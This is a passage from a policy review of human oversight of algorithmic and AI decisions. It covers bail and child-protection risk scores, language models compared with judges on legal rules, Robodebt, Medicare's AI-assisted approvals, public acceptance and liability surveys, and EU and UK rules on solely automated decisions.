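*Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. A trial in Pakistan, *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), randomly assigned 1,559 judges in 118 courts to work with or without JudgeGPT, a newer kind of aid built on generative AI. Judges were more likely to adopt it if they had training tailored to the tool, but judges who use an assistant more do not necessarily decide better.

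### When judges reject a prediction on purpose

Judges may depart from a risk score because they have a different aim rather than because they misjudged the risk. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied what happened when Virginia gave judges risk scores for felony sentencing. Defendants with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores got shorter ones, but they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

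Part of the reason was that judges were systematically lenient to young defendants. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so youth raises their risk score. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because a 19-year-old is less to blame for an impulsive crime than a 40-year-old. If researchers count only reoffending, each lenient sentence for a high-risk teenager looks like under-reliance on the score, even though a judge can fully accept the prediction and still think a longer sentence unjust.

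This objection is weaker for bail. Angelova and colleagues note that bail judges may legally consider only facts relevant to the risk of misconduct, so a judge who pursues another aim is arguably not doing her job. Sentencing, by contrast, has several legitimate aims, and a more accurate prediction helps with only some of them.

A score can also change decisions without changing what a judge believes. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive algorithmic recommendations. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that the recommendations shielded judges from some of the blame if someone they released committed a crime. If so, judges who seem to trust the algorithm are sometimes following it because it reduces their responsibility. The volunteers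 who decided imaginary parole cases with fairness charts had no such reason to follow advice.

### A child-protection experiment with apparent synergy

The strongest field evidence that people can improve on an algorithm comes from child protection. Grimon and Mills ran a randomized trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect there, a team of about five social workers meets to decide whether to send an investigator. The county investigates about 30% of reports.

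For a randomly chosen half of families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 predicting how likely the county was to place the child in foster care within two years. A score of 20 corresponded to a 48% chance. The model was moderately accurate, giving a child who later entered foster care a higher score than one who didn't about 76% of the time. Teams recorded looking at the score in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

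The trial followed 4,681 children through hospital records. Children whose cases came with a score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The share of children in the worst 1% of this index fell by 60%.

These are unusually good outcome measures, because an injury is a real harm and the social workers didn't record it themselves. But the main result is barely statistically significant. The researchers chose the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the method of combining them or the analysis of the worst 1%. Hospital visits also miss neglect that never leads to an injury. The result is a strong reason to repeat the trial, but a county shouldn't count on a 21% reduction.

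The teams investigated about as many families as before and didn't send more investigators to high-scoring children, so their improvement did not come from following the score. Their notes suggest that they spent less time searching old files and more time discussing what had changed in the family. For example, a high score might reflect three reports about a violent stepfather. Those reports matter less if he has since moved out, and more if a caller says he has just come back.

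The workers knew what the new allegation said, but the algorithm was designed not to use it. A child with no history whose teacher reports clear signs of sexual abuse would get a low score, although state law requires an investigation. A child with a long history might get a high score even when the caller describes nothing that legally counts as abuse.

Grimon and Mills conclude that workers with the score did better than either the workers or the algorithm alone, which would be synergy. They measured the gain over unaided workers in a randomized comparison, but estimated the gain over the algorithm with simulations, because a trial in which it decided alone was "legally and practically infeasible". Their conclusion is plausible, since an algorithm that can't read the allegation would make some obvious mistakes. A newer system that could read the caller's report would be harder to beat,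 and the trial didn't test whether workers with the score would still do better than such a system.

Without the score, workers in the trial investigated Black children much more often than other children at similar risk. With it, they investigated low-scoring Black children at about the same rate as other low-scoring children, with no detectable increase in harm. Only 3.6% of the children were recorded as Black, so this finding is tentative.

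*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports another randomized evaluation, of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Unlike the Colorado teams, supervisors who saw a score did more for the highest-risk children, placing more of them in foster care and giving them more services. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and racial disparities did not widen. The fall in reports is encouraging, but part of it could follow directly from the removals, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the family that people were reporting. Whether the benefits of those removals outweighed the harm to the children and parents is partly a question of values.

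### Screeners who saw the wrong score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see whether people notice an algorithm's mistakes on the job. Hotline staff there decide which reports to investigate. They have the caller's account and hundreds of items of data about the family, which a tool condenses into one score. The fault made the tool show some staff scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova examined their decisions in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020).

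Staff changed their decisions after they began using the tool, but they were less likely to follow its scores when those scores were wrong. This was true even for the highest scores, where staff needed a supervisor's approval to leave a report uninvestigated. In a follow-up, Chouldechova and co-authors (2022) also found that decisions moved closer to the algorithm's assessments overall.

The hotline staff did better than the doctors in the heart-sound experiment, most of whom didn't notice that the AI had stopped working. This may be because the staff had more information to check the AI against. The doctors had only the AI's label and a recording that was hard to judge, while a hotline worker who sees a low score for a family with four recent reports can tell that something is wrong.

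"Wrong" here means that the displayed score differed from the one the tool should have calculated. A correctly calculated score can also be wrong about a child, and that mistake may be much harder to spot because the file doesn't contradict it. The study is good evidence that people can catch a data error when they have the underlying data, but not that they can catch a model's errors in general.

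### Language models that follow the law more strictly than judges

Bail and child-protection scores predict what someone will do. Deciding a lawsuit also requires applying legal rules, and language models can now do this well enough for researchers to compare them with judges. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a test that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 American federal judges.

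In the test, a woman is badly hurt in a car accident while her friend is driving. The court has set her damages for pain, disfigurement and similar losses at $750,000. She could recover the full amount under Nebraska law, but Kansas caps such damages at $250,000. The judge must decide which state's law applies. In some versions, the judge must follow a strict rule and use the law of the state where the accident happened. In others, the judge must follow a looser standard and use the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the researchers took to be the state where both friends live. The researchers also varied the location and made either the woman or her friend more sympathetic.

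GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Sympathy did not noticeably sway GPT-5 or the judges. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was also right every time, but some older models did slightly worse than the judges.

The judges applied the cap too rarely, in 31% of their cases rather than the 46% that following the law would have required. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges thought it unjust to deny a disfigured woman most of her compensation. When the standard pointed to Kansas and the woman was sympathetic, only 18% of judges applied the cap. The shortfall was smaller under the strict rule, which left judges less room to reach the result they preferred.

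*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), an earlier experiment, found a similar difference in an appeal by a convicted war criminal. Thirty-one federal judges had tended to favour a sympathetic defendant and give little weight to precedent, the earlier court decision in a similar case. GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was. When precedent supported the conviction but the defendant was sympathetic, the model upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, compared with 40% of the judges. Law students had behaved much like the model.

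These results show that a current model can read a file of legal arguments and apply a stated rule more reliably than busy judges who have 50 minutes for the task. That matters to a litigant who wants the same treatment as everyone else. If two women with identical injuries get $750,000 and $250,000 because different judges heard their cases, at least one of them has reason to complain.

But Posner and Saran warn against treating every departure from the expected answer as a mistake. A standard such as "most significant relationship" is deliberately vague so that judges can take unusual facts into account. In the war crimes case, the judges were free to disagree with the precedent because it wasn't binding. Some scholars also think judges improve the law by resisting rules that produce bad results. But a litigant who loses because a judge dislikes a cap passed by elected legislators may reasonably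 question the judge's authority to disregard it. The experiments can measure how often judges depart from the law, but not whether they should, because that depends on what the role of a judge is, which is disputed.

The tests also left out much of a judge's work. In the car accident case, an earlier judge had already settled the facts. A trial judge must often decide which of two witnesses is lying, and a model that applies the law perfectly to the wrong facts will reach the wrong result. Neither experiment included judges assisted by a model, so neither can show augmentation or synergy.

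Two hundred runs of GPT-5 are also more like one judge deciding the same case 200 times than like 200 judges. An appeal may correct some of the quirks of 61 individual judges, but if every court used one model and it misread a statute, the same mistake would affect every case under that statute, and an appeal to the same model wouldn't help.

A model that answers consistently on one well-prepared case may not do so on others. In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked models whether legal texts covered particular situations, and found that changing the format of the question could produce very different answers. Newer models may be more consistent, but a lawyer who can choose the wording would still have a reason to look for the version that favours her client.

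Posner himself doubts that AI will replace judges soon. In a lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he pointed out that models learn from published opinions, which give the official reasons for a decision but may omit the real ones. None of the judges in the war crimes experiment mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, although it seems to have influenced them. For a case that could go either way, Posner said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." That preference is a reason to choose a human judge even if she is no more accurate.

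### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, often cited as a warning against automated government, did not use AI. From 2015 to 2019, the government used a simple calculation to look for welfare overpayments. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office had annual totals. The system divided each person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported.

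Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, then loses her job and claims benefits from January to June. She correctly reports no income while she is claiming. The calculation spreads her earnings over the whole year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so it looks as if she hid A$13,000. Under the scheme, she would have had to prove that she didn't owe the money, perhaps by finding old payslips from an employer that had closed.

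Staff had previously looked into such mismatches themselves, for example by asking the employer, but the scheme removed most of that work. In 2021, a Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

Robodebt is weak evidence about the accuracy of AI, since the calculation would obviously fail for people with irregular work. It is better evidence about what happens when an agency makes thousands of decisions cheaply and leaves the people affected to find the mistakes. A human reviewer would have helped only if they had the time and authority to investigate. A reviewer who checked only the division would have approved nearly all of the debts.

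People also made the most important decisions. The royal commission found that officials had received legal advice in 2014 that the method would need a change in the law. Requiring a person to approve each debt would not have addressed that failure, because the problem was the policy itself, which every reviewer would have had to apply.

### AI-assisted approvals in Medicare

Medicare, the American health insurance program mainly for people over 65, is testing AI in decisions about whether to pay for treatment. The pilot, WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers a short list of services that the agency running Medicare considers prone to waste or misuse, including some skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and knee operations for arthritis. A doctor can ask for approval in advance,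 or treat the patient first and have the claim reviewed before payment. Private companies use AI to help review the requests.

On paper, the agency requires a licensed clinician to make any decision that a service does not meet Medicare's conditions. Doctors can resubmit a rejected request. The conditions are Medicare's existing coverage rules, which the AI is supposed to apply without inventing new ones.

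The companies, however, earn a share of the money their reviews save. Before the pilot began, doctors' and hospitals' groups warned that this gives the companies a reason to deny or delay care, and that the extra paperwork would hold up treatment even for patients who qualify. The agency says it audits the companies and adjusts their pay based on the quality of their work. The doctors' complaint could be right even if the companies follow the formal rule, because a clinician may sign every refusal but have only a minute to consider each one, with the AI's reasons for refusal already on her screen.

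Complaints alone can't show how often the reviews go wrong, because patients and doctors have little reason to report a quick approval. The success rate of appeals can't show it either, because doctors probably challenge the refusals they think are most clearly wrong. Suppose the companies refuse 1,000 requests, doctors challenge 100 of them and 80 of those challenges succeed. The other 900 refusals could include few mistakes or hundreds, since some patients who deserved treatment will have given up.

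Medicare could find out by having independent doctors review a random sample of all requests, including refusals nobody challenged, without telling them what the AI or the company's clinician had decided. It could also record how long each clinician spent on a case and how often they disagreed with the AI. If clinicians almost never overturned a recommended refusal but the independent doctors often would have, the human review would be a formality.

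## What patients, citizens and mock jurors accept

People may accept an AI's decisions more readily if a person reviews them, even if the reviewer rarely changes them. Surveys can test this, but they measure different things that are easy to confuse: whom people would like to decide, whether they would accept an AI after learning that it is more accurate, and whom they blame when something goes wrong. The same person might prefer a doctor, choose the AI if told it makes fewer mistakes, and still sue the hospital if the AI harmed her.

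### Machines and moral decisions

Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, asked Americans and Canadians about decisions that could cost someone their life or freedom. Most of their nine studies had about 240 participants, recruited online. Each participant read about either a person or a machine making the decision. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that it was appropriate for that person or machine to decide, that it should be the one to decide, and that it should be forbidden from deciding. The table shows the average ratings, with the last item reversed so that higher numbers mean more acceptance:

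| Decision | Person decides | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Risky operation on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| The same operation, and the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

In the scenario for the last two rows, a car has hit a child, who will probably be paralysed. An operation could repair his spine but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Participants preferred the doctor to the machine even when the operation succeeded, so Bigman and Gray conclude that people have reasons to object to machines besides expecting worse results. But one success is weak evidence that a machine is reliable, and participants may still have expected it to do worse in general.

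Bigman and Gray think people object partly because machines seem to lack a full mind. Participants who read about parole rated the machine's ability to feel things such as pain, fear and compassion at 1.2 out of 5, compared with 3.7 for a human committee. In most of the studies, these ratings of mind statistically accounted for much of the difference in acceptance. A more direct test gave the idea less support. When the machine described its emotions in an expressive voice, acceptance hardly changed (2.43, compared with 2.29 for a flat voice). However, the expressive voice convinced few people, since participants still rated the machine's ability to feel at only about 2 out of 5.

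### Learning that the AI is more accurate

Bigman and Gray then gave 201 people a choice between the doctor and the machine for the child's operation. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% chose the machine. When the machine's rate rose to 95% and the doctor's stayed at 75%, 72% chose the machine. Most people were willing to give up a human decision-maker for a large gain in accuracy. The other 28% kept the doctor, although 20 more decisions in every 100 would turn out badly. Some of them may not have believed the figures, and others may have cared about something besides the result.

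In another version, each participant read about only the doctor or only the machine, with a success rate of either 75% or 95%, and learned that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. Without a direct comparison, the higher rate had no detectable effect on how acceptable people found the machine. A poll question such as "Should AI make medical decisions?" may therefore draw strong opposition from people who would choose the AI for their own child if they saw the success rates side by side.

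Many people prefer a doctor advised by a machine to either one alone. When Bigman and Gray offered 100 people all three options, 64 wanted the doctor to decide with the machine's advice, 32 wanted the doctor alone and 4 wanted the machine alone. The question did not include success rates. None of these studies asked people to choose between an AI alone and a doctor who uses the AI but is less accurate than it. The pooled experiments suggest that a hospital may face that choice.

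### What patients say about AI in medicine

Larger surveys also find that people want AI to help doctors but not replace them. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care* surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. The patients generally supported using AI but preferred explainable systems and wanted physicians to lead decisions. The researchers did not select patients at random, so the survey can't show what share of any country's population holds these views. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, which summarises earlier research, reports that patients' comfort with AI depends on a physician supervising the final decision and that they trust AI least in surgery.

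Familiarity with AI has not clearly made people more comfortable with its use in healthcare. *Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare* found that scepticism grew between 2022 and 2024, as ChatGPT became widely known. An analysis of social media posts about AI in medical imaging found the opposite trend, so the result may depend on whom researchers study and how. *Healthcare exceptionalism in patient perspectives on AI* (2026) found that people's comfort with AI in healthcare was closer to their comfort with self-driving cars than to their comfort with familiar uses such as fraud alerts.

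Patients who have a real AI service on offer may be more enthusiastic than survey respondents. *Exploring patient and NHS staff acceptability of artificial intelligence-supported surgical wound monitoring* interviewed patients and staff in a British trial of AI that helped monitor wounds after surgery. Several patients in the group without AI were disappointed to miss out. One patient who had the AI knew that such systems make mistakes but was reassured that it "isn't actually operating on its own".

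Distrust can also make an AI less accurate. In an experiment described by Cambridge Judge Business School, people reporting symptoms for a fictional medical case gave poorer descriptions when they believed they were talking to an AI rather than a doctor. An AI that diagnoses well from complete written cases might therefore do worse with patients who tell it less, and tests on written cases would not reveal the problem.

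### How and when the doctor uses AI

In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, 2026), people in Germany imagined themselves as patients at four eye appointments. The 489 participants in the first experiment trusted the doctor's decisions less when an AI had suggested a diagnosis (5.00 on a seven-point scale) than when it had only highlighted features in the images (5.37) or when the doctor had used no AI (5.28).

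The second experiment, with 570 participants, also varied whether the doctor assessed the images before looking at the AI's output:

| What the AI did | When the doctor saw its output | Trust in the decision | Willingness to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 5.17 | 5.54 |
| Highlighted features | with the images | 5.51 | 5.89 |
| Highlighted features | after her own assessment | 5.54 | 5.84 |
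| Suggested a diagnosis | with the images | 4.87 | 5.38 |
| Suggested a diagnosis | after her own assessment | 5.35 | 5.67 |

A suggested diagnosis reduced trust only when the doctor saw it along with the images. In their comments, participants worried that a wrong suggestion would sway the doctor before she had formed her own opinion. But no arrangement made them significantly more or less willing to follow her advice than if she had used no AI. All four appointments ended with worrying news that called for action, and people may follow the doctor's advice in such cases to be safe, even if they have doubts about how she reached it.

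The participants averaged about 25 years old, and most were employees studying part-time, so older patients with eye disease might answer differently. They also weren't told how accurate any arrangement was. In the experiments with doctors, judging first did not measurably improve accuracy. A hospital that has doctors judge first may therefore gain its patients' trust without making better diagnoses.

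### AI judges and the reassurance of a human reviewer

People also tend to consider human judges fairer than AI ones. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, call this the "human-AI fairness gap". According to IO+'s *Harsh AI judgements*, 6,000 American adults took part in their study and rated the fairness of the procedure at an average of 4.4 out of 7 for human judges and slightly lower for AI judges.

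The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave people a hearing and when its decisions were easier to interpret. In some circumstances, participants considered a case before an AI judge at least as fair as one before a human. This suggests that they cared partly about things a human judge usually provides, such as a chance to speak, and a court could build these into an automated procedure. Giving reasons may also help. A 2026 paper by Henning and Langenbach, listed by Erasmus University Rotterdam, reports that it makes public decisions by AI seem fairer.

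Adding a human reviewer had a larger effect. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants judged the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. The decision-maker was a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. Participants considered the reviewed decisions as fair as purely human ones, even when the reviewer hardly examined the recommendation.

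Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn that this creates a risk of "human-washing", in which a token review makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. For example, a court might give a judge 20 seconds to approve each bail recommendation. She might have time to notice that a file belongs to the wrong person, but not to consider whether the algorithm had misjudged the defendant. The public might still trust the result as much as if she had spent an hour on it.

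With a human reviewer, the fairness gap disappeared among White and conservative participants but only narrowed among Black liberals. A court that looked only at the average could wrongly conclude that a human reviewer had settled the public's doubts.

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* suggests that people find a human reviewer reassuring because they may expect the reviewer to catch errors, consider their circumstances, explain the decision, listen to an objection or take responsibility. Each of these expectations could be wrong. A doctor, for example, may not understand why an AI chose a treatment, or may have no authority to change it. The bail studies also show that human review helps with some judges but not others.

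### Blaming the hospital

Cambridge Judge Business School describes two studies of how the public reacts to injuries caused by medical care. People held the hospital more responsible, and were more likely to take legal action, when AI was involved than when only a human doctor was.

The second study compared three ways for doctors and AI to work together. The AI could do the main task with limited oversight or produce an answer for the doctor to review, or the doctor could combine its input with her own independent assessment. People held the hospital significantly less responsible, and were less likely to complain, when the doctor made her own assessment. The Cambridge researchers suggest that hospitals present AI as part of a collaboration with doctors. That advice is reasonable if the doctors actually make their own assessments, but a hospital could follow it by changing only what it tells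 patients.

### Mock jurors and the doctor who overrules an AI

An AI's advice can also protect a doctor from liability or expose her to it, depending on whether she followed it. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited a representative sample of 2,000 American adults. Participants read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an approved AI to recommend chemotherapy doses. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high. The doctor either accepted or rejected the advice, and in every version the treatment she chose harmed the patient. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

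Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with Americans, Germans and German doctors. They included the doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom they appoint themselves, whereas American cases may go to a lay jury. Higher ratings mean that participants were less inclined to hold the doctor liable:

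| AI's advice and doctor's response | Americans, 2020 | Americans, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for German doctors in the third row, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.)

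All four groups judged the doctor more harshly when she rejected the AI's advice to give standard care than when she accepted it. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, rejecting it and giving the standard treatment did not clearly protect her. Some legal scholars had instead expected that fear of lawsuits would stop doctors from following unusual AI advice.

Among Americans, the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.9 points in 2020 to 0.7 in 2023. Attitudes may have changed, or the drop may reflect differences in how the two surveys recruited participants. Both surveys used the same story about one cancer patient, and unlike jurors in a trial, participants did not hear opposing experts or discuss the case with other jurors.

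People also judged radiologists more harshly for missing a brain bleed that an AI had found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes a 2025 study by Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. Just over 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist missed a brain bleed without using AI, compared with 50% when an AI had missed it too and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

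Information about the AI's errors made participants more lenient toward the radiologist. When she and the AI had both missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's all-clear results are wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. Bernstein thinks people otherwise tend to assume that AI is always right. A low error rate could also help the radiologist by making it seem reasonable to believe an all-clear that she had reached herself.

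Mock jurors' judgments also depended on how the radiologist used the AI. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 follow-up study with 282 mock jurors. In both versions of the case, the AI correctly flagged a scan and the radiologist still missed the bleed. Nearly 75% of participants said she had failed in her duty of care if she read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% if she read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. The patient suffered the same injury in both versions, so participants were responding to how careful the radiologist seemed.

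### The incentive for doctors and hospitals

These judgments give a radiologist a reason to go along with an AI that reports a problem, even when she thinks it is wrong. Suppose an AI reports a bleed on each of 1,000 head scans that she considers clear, and she is right about 980. If she overrules the AI every time, she misses 20 bleeds. If all 20 patients sued and jurors decided as in the 2025 experiment, she would lose about 15 cases, compared with about 11 if there had been no AI. She could avoid those lawsuits by ordering further tests for all 1,000 patients, but 980 of them would have tests they didn't need.

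Further tests may be worth it for something as dangerous as a brain bleed, but they are harder to justify if the next step is a risky biopsy for a harmless lump. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, told Penn State that patients face anxiety, discomfort and higher medical bills as a result. Jurors don't see these harms because nobody sues a radiologist for correctly dismissing a false alarm. They hear only about the cases in which overruling the AI turned out badly.

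The same pressure could correct some under-reliance. The kidney doctors might have accepted more of GPT-5's good advice if they had expected to defend each rejection in court. But the pressure would also discourage doctors from overruling the AI when it is wrong. The mock jurors punished a doctor more severely for a mistake if she had disagreed with the AI, even though people say they want a doctor to check it.

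Hospitals may lower their legal risk by having radiologists read each scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. But this takes more time, and reducing radiologists' work was one of the main benefits of AI in the Swedish breast-screening trial. *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021) notes that liability also influences the companies that develop medical AI. For example, a company that expects hospitals to take the blame for missed diseases might set its software to flag more scans, leaving doctors with more false alarms to overrule.

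All of this evidence comes from imagined lawsuits. Most malpractice cases settle before they reach a jury, though Tobia and colleagues point out that lawyers negotiate with a jury's likely verdict in mind. Doctors may also respond more to what they think juries do than to what juries actually do.

### What surveys can show about legitimacy

In one sense, an institution is legitimate if people accept its right to decide, which surveys can measure. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia note that people obey the law partly because they see its procedures as fair. If defendants see an AI judge's rulings as arbitrary, more may ignore them, even if the AI applies the law more consistently than human judges do. A government that plans to automate bail therefore has good reason to find out what the public thinks, including the groups most likely to come before the court.

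People can accept an unfair practice or reject a good one. Even if 90% of the public approves of a bail system because a judge signs every order, a defendant who is in jail because the judge never read his file has a legitimate complaint. Aversion to machines also doesn't prove that using them is wrong. Bigman and Gray compare it to aversion to vaccines, which influences policy whether or not it is well founded.

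Survey answers also change with details that have little bearing on whether a practice is right. The machine's higher success rate mattered when people saw it next to the doctor's but not when they saw it alone, and a hasty human review made an algorithm seem as fair as a human judge. Better information can correct some of these judgments. But two people who agree on every fact about an AI judge may still disagree about whether a defendant is owed a human one, and a survey can't show which of them is right.

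## Laws and rulings that require a human decision-maker

Legislatures and courts have had to decide when people are entitled to a human decision-maker. Some of their rules bar AI from deciding alone. Others regulate how companies build AI or determine who pays when it causes harm.

### Limits on solely automated decisions

The broadest limit is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. One of the regulation's examples is refusing an online loan application without human involvement.

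The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union and usually called the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency involved. The court held that Article 22 of the GDPR works as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody complains. A company or agency may still automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

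Article 22 therefore often allows an AI to decide alone, as long as a person is available afterwards. The conditions are stricter for health data, which automated decisions may use only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest set out in law. A European clinic could let software screen a consenting patient for eye disease without breaching Article 22, but it would still have to follow the rules on medical devices and medical practice.

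The SCHUFA case began when a bank refused a woman a loan after the agency gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the banks made the decisions.

If the court had accepted that argument, nobody would have owed her a full explanation. SCHUFA could have said it made no decision, and the bank generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the consumer's score was too low.

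A decision can have a human in the loop and still depend on an earlier decision that counts as solely automated. A loan officer may sign every refusal, but if she nearly always follows the score, the agency that calculated it is bound by Article 22. The court did not say how often a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it, so the ruling would be hard to apply to a score that lenders follow in 70% of cases.

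Austria's public employment service developed an algorithm that sorted jobseekers by their chances of finding work, but left the final choice of support to an adviser. In December 2023, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the SCHUFA ruling and sent a case about the algorithm back to a lower court, because the score could itself count as a decision even if an adviser had the final say.

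### When a signature is too thin

Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing 400 loan applications a day, and one clerk must approve each refusal. She has about a minute for each in a seven-hour day. Her screen shows the applicant's name, the score and a button marked "confirm". She needs a manager's permission to approve a loan that the software recommends refusing, and she has never asked for it.

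Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR with a token human review. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If a bank clerk confirms each of an algorithm's loan refusals but meets none of these conditions, the refusals are still solely automated. They would not be if she could read the whole file, ask an applicant about a gap in his income and approve the loan herself.

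Courts have examined whether people actually reviewed the decisions they signed off on. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's deactivation of drivers whom its software had flagged for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the company had not shown this review to be much more than symbolic, and treated the decisions as automated.

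A review can be more than a formality even if the reviewer rarely disagrees with the software. If 99 out of 100 refusals by the software are right, an officer who catches every mistake will overturn only one. Her record will look almost the same as that of a colleague who confirms everything. A regulator could tell them apart by checking what each officer reads, or by inserting some obviously wrong recommendations, as researchers have done with doctors.

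The legal test is whether the reviewer could change the result, so a reviewer can meet it while making decisions worse. An officer who overturns 20 sound refusals and misses the one mistaken refusal still counts as meaningfully involved. In the pooled experiments, when the AI alone did better than people alone, people with the final say did worse on average than the AI. A bank whose AI outperforms its staff could therefore make its decisions less accurate by adding human review to satisfy Article 22.

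### Explaining an automated decision

In February 2025, the CJEU ruled on what a person can learn about an automated decision. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her too likely not to pay, and she wanted to know why.

The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. A formula would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. The agency might instead tell her how different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill. She could check that explanation against her own records and use it to contest the decision.

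An agency can't refuse to give an explanation just by calling its method a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the person's right to know. This kind of explanation is meant to help someone challenge a decision already made against her, unlike the explanations in the experiments with radiologists.

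In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22, which contains these rights, as part of a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the change would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change.

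The Council of the EU announced its agreed position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations can start only once the European Parliament settles its own position. The existing Article 22 applies until the two institutions agree on a text.

### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced its version of Article 22. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, dates the change to 5 February 2026 and describes it as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system based on safeguards. A British lender can now let software refuse a loan without meeting one of the old exceptions. It must tell the applicant about the decision and let her respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

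The new articles in the British version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling (using personal data to predict things such as someone's health or behaviour). Ministers can also, with Parliament's approval, make regulations declaring that particular kinds of involvement are or are not meaningful. A future government could use that power to rule out one-minute reviews or to accept them.

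Automated decisions that use health data, ethnicity or other sensitive information remain restricted. Software that relies on health data needs either the patient's explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a contractual or legal basis. The reform therefore loosens restrictions much more for automated lending than for automated medicine.

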